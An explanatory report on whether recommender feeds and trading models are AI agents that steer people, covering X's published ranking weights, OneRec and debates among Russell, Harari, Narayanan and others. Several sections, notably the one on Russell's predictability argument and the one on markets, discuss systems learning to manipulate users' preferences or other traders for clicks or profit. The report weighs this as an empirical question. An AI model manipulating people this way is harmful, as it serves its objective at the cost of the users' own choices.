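# Whether Recommender Systems and Trading Models Are AI That Shapes Human Choices

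## How recommender systems and trading models work

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular user. Social networks use recommenders to fill their feeds, and shops and streaming services use them to choose which products and films a customer sees first. A trading model is software that predicts prices or order flow (the buy and sell orders arriving at a market) and decides, or helps decide, what to buy and sell. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms run these models, which place a large share of the orders in financial markets.

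In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes recommenders as the engine that makes Facebook and YouTube what they are. In AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, he says they are probably the type of AI that most shapes online experience. Some writers go further and treat recommenders and trading models as the first powerful AI agents, already moving people toward outcomes they never chose. Others see them as narrow statistical tools that companies run for their own ends.

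That dispute combines three questions: whether the systems are AI, whether they are agents, and whether they steer people toward outcomes they did not choose. The answers can differ. For example, a chess program is AI but does not steer anyone, and a supermarket can steer shoppers without AI by placing sweets beside the till.

Legal definitions of AI are relevant to the first question, while the other two depend on how the software works. An agent here is a system whose design or training selects its actions for their effects on the world, so that it would act differently if those effects changed. A weather model is not an agent in this sense, because its forecast would stay the same whatever people did with it. Steering means moving people's choices in a direction that serves the system's objective, whether or not anyone intended it. The objective is the quantity its builders set it to increase,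 such as expected clicks, watch time or trading profit. Determining whether a system has steered someone requires the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done under another system or none.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its "For You" feed, so its recommender is convenient to follow from start to finish.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to the description that X (2026) released with its code in May, one component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a second, Phoenix, searches all other posts. Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. *A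 Like Is Worth 0.5*, a third-party reading of the fuller code that X released in August 2026, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed.

A model then estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, follow or mute its author, and so on. X's May description lists fifteen such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are quantities such as seconds of viewing time.

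The system then has to turn those predictions into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Suppose a like carries a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15. Post A has a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. Post B has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. Post B goes higher in the feed, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Someone at the company chooses the weights, and with these probabilities B ranks above A only if a reply counts for more than six likes.

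Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X's actual weights in August were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. With those weights, post B still scores higher than post A, 0.12 to 0.10. But X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. If the user follows A's account but not B's, B's score drops to 0.09 and A ranks higher.

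Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights, and a predicted report has a weight of −234. The scoring formula multiplies this weight by the chance that this viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports other people have filed. Some people divided 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's developers added a note to the code explaining the error. According to the developers, reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so the weight has to be large to have a noticeable effect on the score. A report probability of 0.00005 lowers the score by about 0.012.

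The choice of which reactions to count matters as much as their weights. Twitter also released ranking code in 2023, and Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found that it was a standard algorithm of the kind most major platforms use to predict engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. In the full essay at the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan noted with approval that the formula did not appear to include dwell time, the time a user lingers on a post. People linger on trashy content that they would never share. The August 2026 code does include dwell time, at 0.004 per predicted second. Taken at face value, ten seconds of predicted dwell time adds as much to a post's score as a like probability of 0.08.

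After scoring the posts, the system sorts them, with some adjustments. For example, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account does not fill the screen. The system then logs the user's reactions, which become training data for the next version of the prediction model. These logs cover only the posts the system showed, so they don't record how the user would have responded to posts that did not appear in the feed.

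People also keep adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reports, from his reading of successive code releases, that the weight on likes had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

### From forecast to order

A trading model also starts with a prediction. Its inputs might be recent price changes, trading volume, the queue of unfilled orders, company accounts or the text of news stories. Its output is usually an expected return over some period, from a fraction of a second to several months. These forecasts are weak, but a firm can make money with predictions only slightly better than a coin toss if it makes a great many of them and keeps its costs down.

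The second step is position sizing, or how much to buy. A standard approach rewards expected profit and penalises risk. If *f* is the share of capital to invest, the model picks the *f* that maximises

*f* × (forecast return − cost) − ½ × risk aversion × *f*² × variance

Variance measures how widely the return tends to swing, and risk aversion is a number that the firm sets to express how much it dislikes those swings. The penalty grows with the square of the position while the expected profit grows only in proportion to it, so beyond some point a bigger bet is a worse one. For a purchase starting from no holding, that point is

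*f* = (forecast return − cost) / (risk aversion × variance)

In one example, the forecast return is 0.10%, the trading cost is 0.04%, the risk aversion is 3 and the variance is 0.0004 (a typical swing of 2%). The top of the fraction is 0.0006 and the bottom is 0.0012, so the model puts half the capital into the asset. The position is sensitive to these inputs. If the forecast is 0.07%, the position shrinks to a quarter of the capital, and if it is 0.04%, there is no trade. With the original forecast, doubling the typical swing to 4% quadruples the variance and cuts the position to an eighth of the capital.

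The firm then executes the trade. If a $10 million fund puts half its capital into the trade, sending the whole $5 million order at once may use up the cheapest offers and push up the price. The expected profit after costs is only 0.06% of the order, or $3,000, so a small extra rise in the purchase price would eliminate it. Execution software therefore splits the order into pieces and spreads them over minutes or hours, monitoring how the price responds. The firm records the prices it got and uses them to re-estimate its forecasts and costs.

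Both kinds of system predict an outcome, then choose the action that scores best on a set objective given that prediction. This report calls that approach "predictive optimisation", using the term more broadly than its original meaning. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined it in *Against Predictive Optimization* for automated decisions about individuals that rest on machine-learned predictions of their futures, such as setting bail from a predicted re-arrest or screening job applicants by predicted performance. They argue that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can show how a system avoids a list of recurring flaws. The wider sense used here includes feeds and trades and does not imply that a system is illegitimate.

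One of the flaws on the list applies more widely, though. A decision based on a prediction can change the thing predicted. For example, setting a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. Recommenders and trading models can both have this effect. A recommender shows its choice directly to the person whose response it is predicting, while a trading model sends an order to a market and reaches most of the people it affects only through the price.

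### How the systems learn

Engineers train these systems with three main methods, which differ in how far the training rewards a system for the consequences of its actions.

Supervised learning trains a model on past examples with known answers. For a recommender, an example might be a user, a post, and whether the user liked it. The model outputs a probability *p* of a like, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, commonly −log *p* when the user liked the post and −log(1 − *p*) when they did not. If the user liked the post, the penalty is 2.3 for a model that predicted a 10% chance and 0.69 for one that predicted 50%. Training rewards only accurate prediction, and other code then uses the predictions to choose how to rank posts or how large a trade to make.

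A bandit method learns by choosing options and observing the results. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, who can learn what a machine pays only by playing it. The method has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying others that might be better. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an optional bandit mode in X's August code, off by default, for new posts with few views. The mode draws a possible like rate for each such post at random from the range that the evidence allows, then tries the post with the most promising draw. In the basic version of the problem, playing one machine does not change the machines available later.

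Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The system learns by trial and error to maximise reward, often a sum over many steps, and its actions can change the situation it faces next. The usual sum is

reward now + *g* × reward at the next step + *g*² × reward at the step after, and so on

where *g*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a sensational video earns a reward of 1.0 today but leaves the user tired of the app, so that tomorrow brings only 0.3. A better video earns 0.8 on both days. With *g* at 0 the system looks only at today and picks the sensational video. With *g* at 0.9 the totals are 1.27 and 1.52, and it picks the better one. The first is a myopic system, which gives no weight to later responses, and the second is a long-horizon system, which optimises a total over many interactions.

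The longer horizon helps the user in this example, but it may not in others, because a long-horizon system can also increase its total reward by changing what the user wants so that later rewards are easier to get. Whether live feeds learn to do this is an empirical question. In trading, reinforcement learning is particularly suited to executing large orders, because each piece of an order shifts the price for the pieces that follow.

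### Transformers and generative recommenders

Since 2025, several large platforms have rebuilt the prediction step around the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer learns which parts of a sequence help to predict what comes next. In a recommender, the sequence is a record of what a user watched, liked and skipped, instead of the text a chatbot uses.

X released the first code for its new design on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The ranking model is a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. It takes the user's engagement history and the candidate posts as input and outputs the probabilities used in the weighted sum. A restriction on the network stops candidates from influencing one another, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch.

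X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics." That may well be true of how its system predicts what a user will do. But people at X still set by hand how much each predicted reaction counts, how much to discount strangers' posts, and how strictly to limit repeated authors.

The change also makes the code harder to interpret. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged the newer release less transparent than it first appears. In earlier versions, a preference for Elon Musk's posts was visible in the code. A bias in a trained transformer would be in its learned weights, where no one could find it by reading the source code. Wiedemann wrote before the August release, which added the working weights, the training code, and synthetic data for outsiders to experiment on.

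Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went further and replaced most of the pipeline. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains why. The older system was a cascade in which one model retrieved candidates, another narrowed them down, and a third ranked the rest. Kuaishou had hundreds of goals, and the stages worked toward different and sometimes conflicting ones. Moving and storing data between stages used more than half of the computing resources.

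OneRec generates recommendations roughly as a language model generates a sentence. Billions of videos are too many for each to have its own token, so the engineers give each video a code of three tokens. They turn the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images into numbers, and adjust these so that videos with overlapping audiences end up close together. They then group the videos into clusters, and each video's nearest cluster gives its first token. They subtract the cluster's centre from the video's numbers and cluster the remainders to get the second token, then repeat this step for the third. The first token describes the video coarsely, and the next two add finer detail.

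One half of the network, the encoder, takes in data about the user: basic details such as age and gender, the last 20 videos, 256 videos that drew a strong positive response, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 more. The other half, the decoder, outputs three tokens, which the system uses to look up a video. Training starts with supervised learning on videos that users had already received. The old recommender chose those videos, so a model that only imitates the data learns to reproduce the old recommender's choices. The engineers point out that this limits how good the new model can become.

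Kuaishou's way past the ceiling is reinforcement learning. For a sample of users, the model generates 512 videos each. A separate reward model scores every video for that user, having learned from data on clicks, likes, viewing and other reactions. Training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the average score is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a video scoring 0.30 has an advantage of 2, and the model becomes more likely to generate it. The model becomes less likely to generate videos that score below the average. The reward model replaces the hand-tuned weighted sum with a learned one that varies by user. Engineers still adjust how heavily each reaction counts when they train the reward model, and they can add rewards for commercial needs.

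OneRec's preference reward scores one video at a time and includes no explicit total over a user's future visits. How far ahead a system optimizes is a separate design choice from whether it uses reinforcement learning, although people often take the method as a sign that a system plans ahead.

By June 2025, OneRec was handling about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version. Time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the lighter one, and running costs were 10.6% of the old pipeline's. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports a 1.68% gain in total watch time from OneRec. Kuaishou has since extended the generative approach to online shopping with *OneMall* (2026), and *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) applies it to advertising on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

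## The case that they are already powerful AI agents

The people who hold this view include AI researchers, technology critics and a historian. They rarely set it out step by step, but their versions have enough in common to be combined into one argument:

1. A recommender has an objective, such as clicks or watch time.
2. It acts on a very large number of people.
3. It learns from their reactions.
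4. Its objective differs from what those people want.
5. So it moves them toward its objective and away from what they would otherwise have chosen.

The claim that a recommender has an objective is mostly conceptual, since X's weighted sum is an objective by definition. The claims about reach and learning are empirical, and hardly anyone disputes them in outline. The mismatch between clicks and satisfaction is partly true by definition, since the two are different things, but its size is empirical.

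The conclusion doesn't follow from the other four claims alone. A system could have a crude objective, a huge audience and constant feedback, and still only find what each person already likes. The argument rules this out only if content can change people, changing them serves the objective better than catering to them, and training produces a system that does so. These are empirical claims, and they are where the case is most open to challenge.

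### What counts as an agent

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, defines agents broadly. In a World Economic Forum podcast interview soon after his BBC Reith Lectures of December 2021, he said an agent is something that acts on the basis of what it has perceived. A thermostat qualifies because it measures the temperature and switches the heater on or off. Russell sees a continuum from thermostats to human beings, with no particular number of rules at which software becomes AI. A feed that picks the next post from a record of clicks is somewhere on that continuum, but we can infer very little from this about how much power it has.

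The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses a stricter definition of AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, the transcript of a public conversation in October 2024, he says that AI must be able to make decisions, invent ideas, and learn and change by itself. He thinks feed algorithms could do this in a very narrow field. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter gave them the goal of increasing engagement, and through trial and error on millions of users, the algorithms learned that outrage was the easiest way to do it. The decisions Harari has in mind are concrete, such as which post goes at the top of the feed or which video plays next. News editors used to make that kind of choice, and he counts theirs among the first jobs that machines took over.

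In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari applies the idea to Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, when Facebook's algorithms repeatedly recommended posts by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, to hundreds of thousands of people. Facebook later admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. In the passage reprinted in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari objects that this admission leaves most of the blame with users. He compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than printing presses because they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes instead.

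Saying that a ranking formula "could have" chosen otherwise can simply mean that it would have promoted different posts if users had responded differently, which doesn't require free will. If sermons on compassion had drawn more engagement than hatred did, a system built to maximise engagement would have promoted the sermons without any change to its objective. A printing press, by contrast, prints whatever is on the plate, however readers respond. On this reading the feed is an agent in a modest sense, because its choices depend on their effects, or at least on their immediate effects on clicks and comments. Choosing posts for their lasting effects on people would require more, and Harari's examples don't show that the algorithms did so.

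### Power without general intelligence

None of these writers thinks feed algorithms are clever. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us* reproduces a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) in which Russell writes that they "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the entire world because they directly influence billions of people. *This year's Reith Lectures ask* (Leszkiewicz, 2021) reports that he said in his lectures that they have more power over people's "cognitive intake than any dictator in human history." In *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021), an interview, he also used them as his example of how a machine could pose a serious risk without being more intelligent than humans in all things.

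Part of the argument is that a recommender with many users can change many choices without being persuasive in any single case. If a billion people each make one choice a day and a recommender changes one choice in a thousand, it changes a million choices a day. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) cites figures for how much time people spend on such platforms. Facebook users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion hours a day in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. Recommenders don't drive all of that time, but Vendrov and Nixon took 2.4 billion hours a day as a reasonable order of magnitude, equivalent to 100 million people watching around the clock.

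Control matters as well as time. A search engine has to answer the query someone typed, whereas a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. Narayanan makes this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, although he does not support the view that feeds are powerful agents.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024), Harari argues that a narrow AI gets its power from the banking or media system into which people put it. He compares it to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States. That lawyer would be weaker than any lion in the savannah, but is more powerful than all the world's lions inside the American legal system, because the lawyer knows how to use that system. Harari expects the danger to come from "AI bureaucrats" rather than rebellious robots.

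Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against the attention economy, have the best-known slogan for this position. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) called social media "the first contact between A.I. and humanity" and said that humanity lost. They described chatbots as the second contact. In a talk by Harris and Raskin, which The Singju Post transcribed, Raskin calls social media feeds "curation AI" and generative models "creation AI." Harris describes the feeds as a fairly simple technology that engineers built to maximise engagement, without intending the consequences.

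This is hard to fault as a claim about reach, but the essay also blames curation AI for more polarisation, worse mental health and the unravelling of democracy. As support, it links to press reports about Facebook's internal research and to a poll in which 61% of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly. The poll can't show that feeds caused that belief. Harari argues that local conditions can't be the cause because the same breakdown in conversation has happened in the United States, Israel, France and Brazil. That counts against purely local explanations, but it doesn't show that ranking algorithms are the cause rather than something else those countries had in common, such as smartphones or social media itself, both of which would exist without ranked feeds.

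### The feedback loop

Recommender systems and the people who use them keep changing each other. People's choices supply the data that trains a recommender, its recommendations influence their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. A billboard also reaches many people, but it doesn't change when they ignore it. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop deserves its own field of study.

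Librarians, friends and television advertisements have long influenced what people choose. Pedreschi and colleagues think AI has magnified five features of that influence. Recommenders are present on every kind of platform, and personal data makes their suggestions more persuasive. The systems record what they suggested and what each person did. Companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the number of interactions between users and items is enormous.

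A system can steer people without persuasion or any preference shift (a change in what they want). In one of their examples, from 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. The drivers still wanted a quick route, but the apps' advice changed which one they took. The resulting traffic then changed the travel times on which the next advice depended.

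Pedreschi and colleagues are cautious about how strong the loop is. Only a handful of studies model it, and their data typically record what people chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand. Outsiders also don't know how often platforms retrain their models. One theoretical study they review, by Jiang and colleagues, found that a perfectly accurate recommender makes a user's interests degenerate quickly, while some randomness in the user's choices and a larger pool of items slow this down. It would be worrying if this happened on real platforms, but the result comes from a mathematical model. There is good evidence that the loop exists, but its strength, and whether it makes any given social problem worse or better, are largely unmeasured.

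### Objectives that users did not choose

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a thought experiment in which a superintelligent robot, told to make paper clips, turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) presents YouTube as an early real case of the same problem. The company set its algorithm to maximize viewing time, and users and computer scientists began to notice it recommending increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos.

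Vendrov and Nixon argue that platforms optimise for clicks, time spent and daily active users because these are easy to measure and improve, although they correlate only weakly with what users care about. They call a recommender aligned if it aims at what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. Such a recommender might show users once a month how they had divided their time between politics, sport and education, ask how they would ideally divide it, and steer them toward that.

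They then estimated the harm from this mismatch. If aligned recommenders made those 2.4 billion daily hours 1% better for the people spending them, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years (years in full health) every year. Unaligned recommenders scored between 20 and 23 on a system for scoring the world's problems from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared with 20 for climate change and 27 for risks from AI. The 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything."

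The original post also blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation. In 2021 the authors added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative", but saying that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. That seems right, because their strongest reason for working on recommenders doesn't require these harms to be real. They argued that the work would be good practice for aligning far more capable AI, since billions of users provide quick feedback on whether a method works.

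Vendrov and Nixon also describe recommenders as the product of "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world", and they include thousands of engineers in that process. The powerful agent in their account is arguably the company and its software together. Raskin gives an example that supports this reading in his conversation with Harari. Citing documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, he says Facebook could have reduced misinformation and hate speech more by removing the reshare button once a post had been shared twice than it did by spending billions of dollars on content moderation. He says the company declined because engagement would have fallen a little. If his account is accurate, the objective conflicted with the public interest, but people at Facebook chose to keep it.

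Researchers can at least measure the mismatch between what people value and what feeds amplify. Myers reports on Stanford work that does this in *Your "For You" Algorithm Disagrees With You*. Whether the gap is large enough to matter depends on what users would choose on reflection, and showing someone a low-value post is not by itself evidence that the feed has changed them.

### Russell's predictability argument

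Russell argues that a system designed only to maximize clicks would end up changing people. He says that changing users' preferences to make users more predictable gets more clicks than showing them what they already like, because predictable users click on more of what the system sends.

Suppose a user with varied tastes clicks on 10% of recommendations. Over 1,000 recommendations, catering to those tastes yields 100 clicks. Now suppose the system uses the first 200 to show material that gets clicks only 6% of the time but narrows the user's tastes and raises the click rate to 15% for the remaining 800. The total is 12 + 120 = 132 clicks, so the system gets more clicks by changing the user. A myopic system would never do this, because each of the first 200 recommendations is less likely to get a click than catering to the user's existing tastes. If the material that narrowed tastes were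 also the most clickable at the time, even a myopic system would show it, but the narrowing would be a side effect.

Russell's argument therefore depends on how far ahead real systems optimise. In the World Economic Forum interview, he says they learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next item based on the history so far, that maximises the long-term rate of clicking. This description doesn't obviously fit the designs companies have since published. X's formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, and the preference reward in Kuaishou's OneRec scores one video at a time.

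He thinks the algorithm does not understand what it is doing or know that human beings exist. It represents a person as "simply a click history" of perhaps the last 100 or 1,000 interactions. He does not accuse the companies of planning polarisation, which he calls a by-product, but he says nobody wants to change an algorithm that makes money. Producers of clickbait and disinformation also exploit the process. He thinks hundreds of small nudges a day can change someone a great deal, and that systems that understood human psychology could do much more, so that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome." OneRec already draws on up to about 100,000 past videos per user, although a longer history is not the same as an understanding of psychology.

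The political part of the argument is weaker. Russell's *Human Compatible* says that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. Its main support for this in the passage is that it is hard to imagine articles that die-hard centrists would reliably click on. It then lists the consequences, which range from a revival of fascism to the possible break-up of the EU and NATO. Freitas-Groff quotes the list in full in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

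He was much more cautious in the later interview. He called the available data suggestive but not conclusive, and said the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we built." The companies hold records of trillions of interactions a week, and he complained that even Facebook's oversight board could not see them.

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that current ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, or much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguishes changing preferences from giving information. If YouTube introduces someone to a new channel, that person may go on to watch dozens of its videos, so the algorithm has a reason to make such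 introductions. But the viewer may have wanted that kind of video all along and not known where to find it. The objection is a good one because either explanation would account for the same rise in viewing. Researchers have since tested Russell's mechanism formally. One Berkeley team, which included Russell, found that certain recommenders do try to manipulate preferences, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

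### The version for markets

The argument applies to trading models with some changes. Their objective is profit after costs and risk, and they affect people by helping to set share prices, which people then act on. A saver who sees a fund falling may sell, and a company whose shares have risen may issue more. Trading models then respond to the resulting orders, which completes a loop much like the one Pedreschi and colleagues describe.

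In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Harris says that stock market traders are now mostly AIs. How true that is depends on how much automated trading counts as AI. Harari's lawyer analogy doesn't depend on this, since even a very simple program can move a great deal of money once it has access to an exchange.

It is harder to argue that a trading model's objective leads it to steer people. A recommender needs its users to click, whereas a trading model can often profit from predicting what people will do without needing them to do anything in particular. Trading models also compete. One makes money if a price rises and another if it falls, so they do not all push investors in the same direction. The closest parallel to Russell's argument is a model that learns to influence other traders, for example by buying conspicuously so that others follow, and then selling to them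 at the higher price. That would be steering in the full sense, but whether models learn to do it is an empirical question.

Without that, the market version is a claim about many systems acting together. Each model follows a rule that makes sense for its owner, and the combined orders produce prices that nobody chose, as in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The traffic in Leonia arose similarly from apps that each picked routes to save their own users time.

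## The case that they are narrow tools run by companies

People who reject the agent view mostly accept that feeds reach billions of people and learn from their clicks, but they deny that this gives the software a power of its own. They include a computer scientist who finds ranking algorithms simple, political scientists who think audiences mostly get what they came for, and an activist who thinks Big Tech oversells its ability to persuade. Several of them are also harsh critics of the platforms.

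### Prediction without a plan

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says that most major recommenders essentially check how similar users reacted to similar posts. They measure similarity mainly by past behaviour. Two users are similar if they engaged with similar posts, and two posts are similar if similar users engaged with them. From these records alone, an algorithm can detect that some films share a quality that certain viewers like. It stores that quality as an unlabelled number and doesn't need data identifying the films as comedies.

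Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan their expertise goes into designing the apps, and very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking. One result is advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success, and it doesn't count the people who leave the page in disgust.

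A typical ranker also does not plan ahead. A platform would like to know whether showing a particular post will keep a user coming back next year, but it has no good way to trace that effect to a single ranking decision. Engagement is useful because it gives immediate feedback on every post. This counts against Russell's argument, which depends on a system that can connect today's post with much later clicks.

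Narayanan adds that the predictions are not very good. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. He says this is because people are "just not that predictable." But a low engagement rate isn't quite the same as poor prediction, because a model that gives a post a 1% chance of a like is accurate if one user in a hundred likes it.

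None of this limits how much influence a recommender can have. Narayanan thinks recommenders are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in the aggregate. If one post is 10% more engaging than another, the algorithm can compound the difference until the first has a hundred times the reach. People who make posts for a living notice this and adapt. He argues that this weakens institutions such as journalism and science, because platforms reward whatever engages people and ignore those institutions' standards of quality. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise say that calling AI "normal" does not understate its impact, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

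### Audiences that already existed

Another reason to doubt the power of recommenders is that people may already want what they watch. This argument is best developed for far-right videos on YouTube. Many journalists and some scholars believed that YouTube's algorithm had learned to show moderate viewers such videos because doing so increased watch time, and that the videos radicalised them. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips called this the "Zombie Bite" theory, in a passage that Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes.

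Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, proposed a supply-and-demand explanation. On the supply side, YouTube made political video very cheap to produce. One person with a laptop can make an hour of it in an hour and live on donations from a small but devoted audience. The psychologist Jordan Peterson was receiving more than $33,000 a month through the crowdfunding site Patreon before he deleted his account. On the demand side, unemployment, isolation and distrust of institutions had already made some people, especially young men, receptive to extreme views. They switched from television to YouTube when it offered videos that matched those views, which television did not. In this account, the recommender matches viewers with videos but does not create the taste for them.

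Munger and Phillips found that far-right viewing had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such videos. Most of the later growth in right-wing viewing came from mainstream conservatives. These trends are hard to reconcile with an algorithm that pulls more and more people toward the extreme. Recommendations may still have contributed to the rise before 2017, and Munger and Phillips accept that outsiders can't fully separate the algorithm's influence from viewers' interest.

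Horta Ribeiro led a study showing that many people who commented on "alt-right" videos had earlier commented on milder channels. Munger and Phillips criticised how the study fitted its data to the radicalisation story, and Horta Ribeiro agreed that they had touched on a key issue.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from a wider review of research. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. In a separate study of far-right videos on the site, 41% of views came from links on other websites and 36% came directly after another YouTube video. When the far-right social network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, people used other sites and consumed about as much fringe content as before. Co-author David Rothschild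 said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to arrive at YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

This is good evidence against the most alarming claims about recommenders, but it covers only false and extremist material, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Most recommendations are for songs, recipes, shoes and jokes, where people often have no strong prior preference and may be easier to steer. Even on misinformation, researchers disagree about the extent of the problem. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate in which another commentary in *Nature* called misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

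The main problem with the argument from demand is that past exposure partly shapes demand. Someone who subscribes to a channel and visits it every day seems to be seeking it out, but may have found it through a recommendation a year earlier. Budak and colleagues concede that such feedback loops make it hard to separate what audiences want from what algorithms do.

Video creators are also part of the loop. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) treats audience measurement as the key mechanism. YouTube constantly shows creators their counts of views and likes, and they change their videos in response. Viewers then choose among videos shaped by earlier viewers' reactions.

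### The sales pitch for persuasion

Advertising companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate how well they can change people's behaviour. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow accuses these companies' critics of believing the sales pitch. He was answering the business professor Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that companies use personal data to predict and modify what people do. Doctorow thinks Zuboff is right to distrust what technology companies say about themselves, but says she makes an exception for what they tell advertisers. Large advertising sales could also come from a popular delusion or a monopoly, so they don't prove that the product works.

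Doctorow argues that most of what looks like mind control is finding the right audience. A company selling nappies does well to advertise near maternity wards, and personal data lets it find new parents much more precisely. Neither method persuades anyone to have a baby. Political campaigns likewise use the data to find people who already agree with them.

Doctorow accepts that some techniques, such as a countdown timer on a checkout page, bypass people's judgement, but says most people soon stop responding to them. FarmVille, a game that spread through Facebook, was briefly hard to avoid, yet its maker, Zynga, lost half its users within two years of its peak. He suggests that companies collect ever more data because each technique stops working so quickly. The gains are also small in absolute terms. If an advertisement triples the share of people who buy something from 0.2% to 0.6%, 994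 out of every 1,000 still don't buy it.

This is more a reason to distrust the companies' claims than a measurement of how persuasive their systems are. It also applies poorly to feeds, because a system that is bad at getting people to spend money on advertised products could still be good at getting someone who is already watching to watch another free video.

Targeting can also steer what people do without changing their opinions. Doctorow says that cheap targeting helped people who secretly shared a political aim find one another, and that this sped up movements from Black Lives Matter to the white nationalists who marched in Charlottesville. He also thinks that companies get far more influence from dominance than from manipulation. By his figure, Google handles more than 86% of web searches, so the order of its results affects what a great many people believe. He therefore disagrees with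 Zuboff about where the power comes from. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks both are right, and wrote in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that surveillance and monopoly are each damaging in their own way.

### Who chooses the objective

If the software is a tool, someone is using it, and talk of what "the algorithm" wants can hide who that is. In 2018, for example, Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum much like X's, in which its staff gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 they realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 they cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. They kept the weight of comments high, and Narayanan suspects this continued to reward divisive posts.

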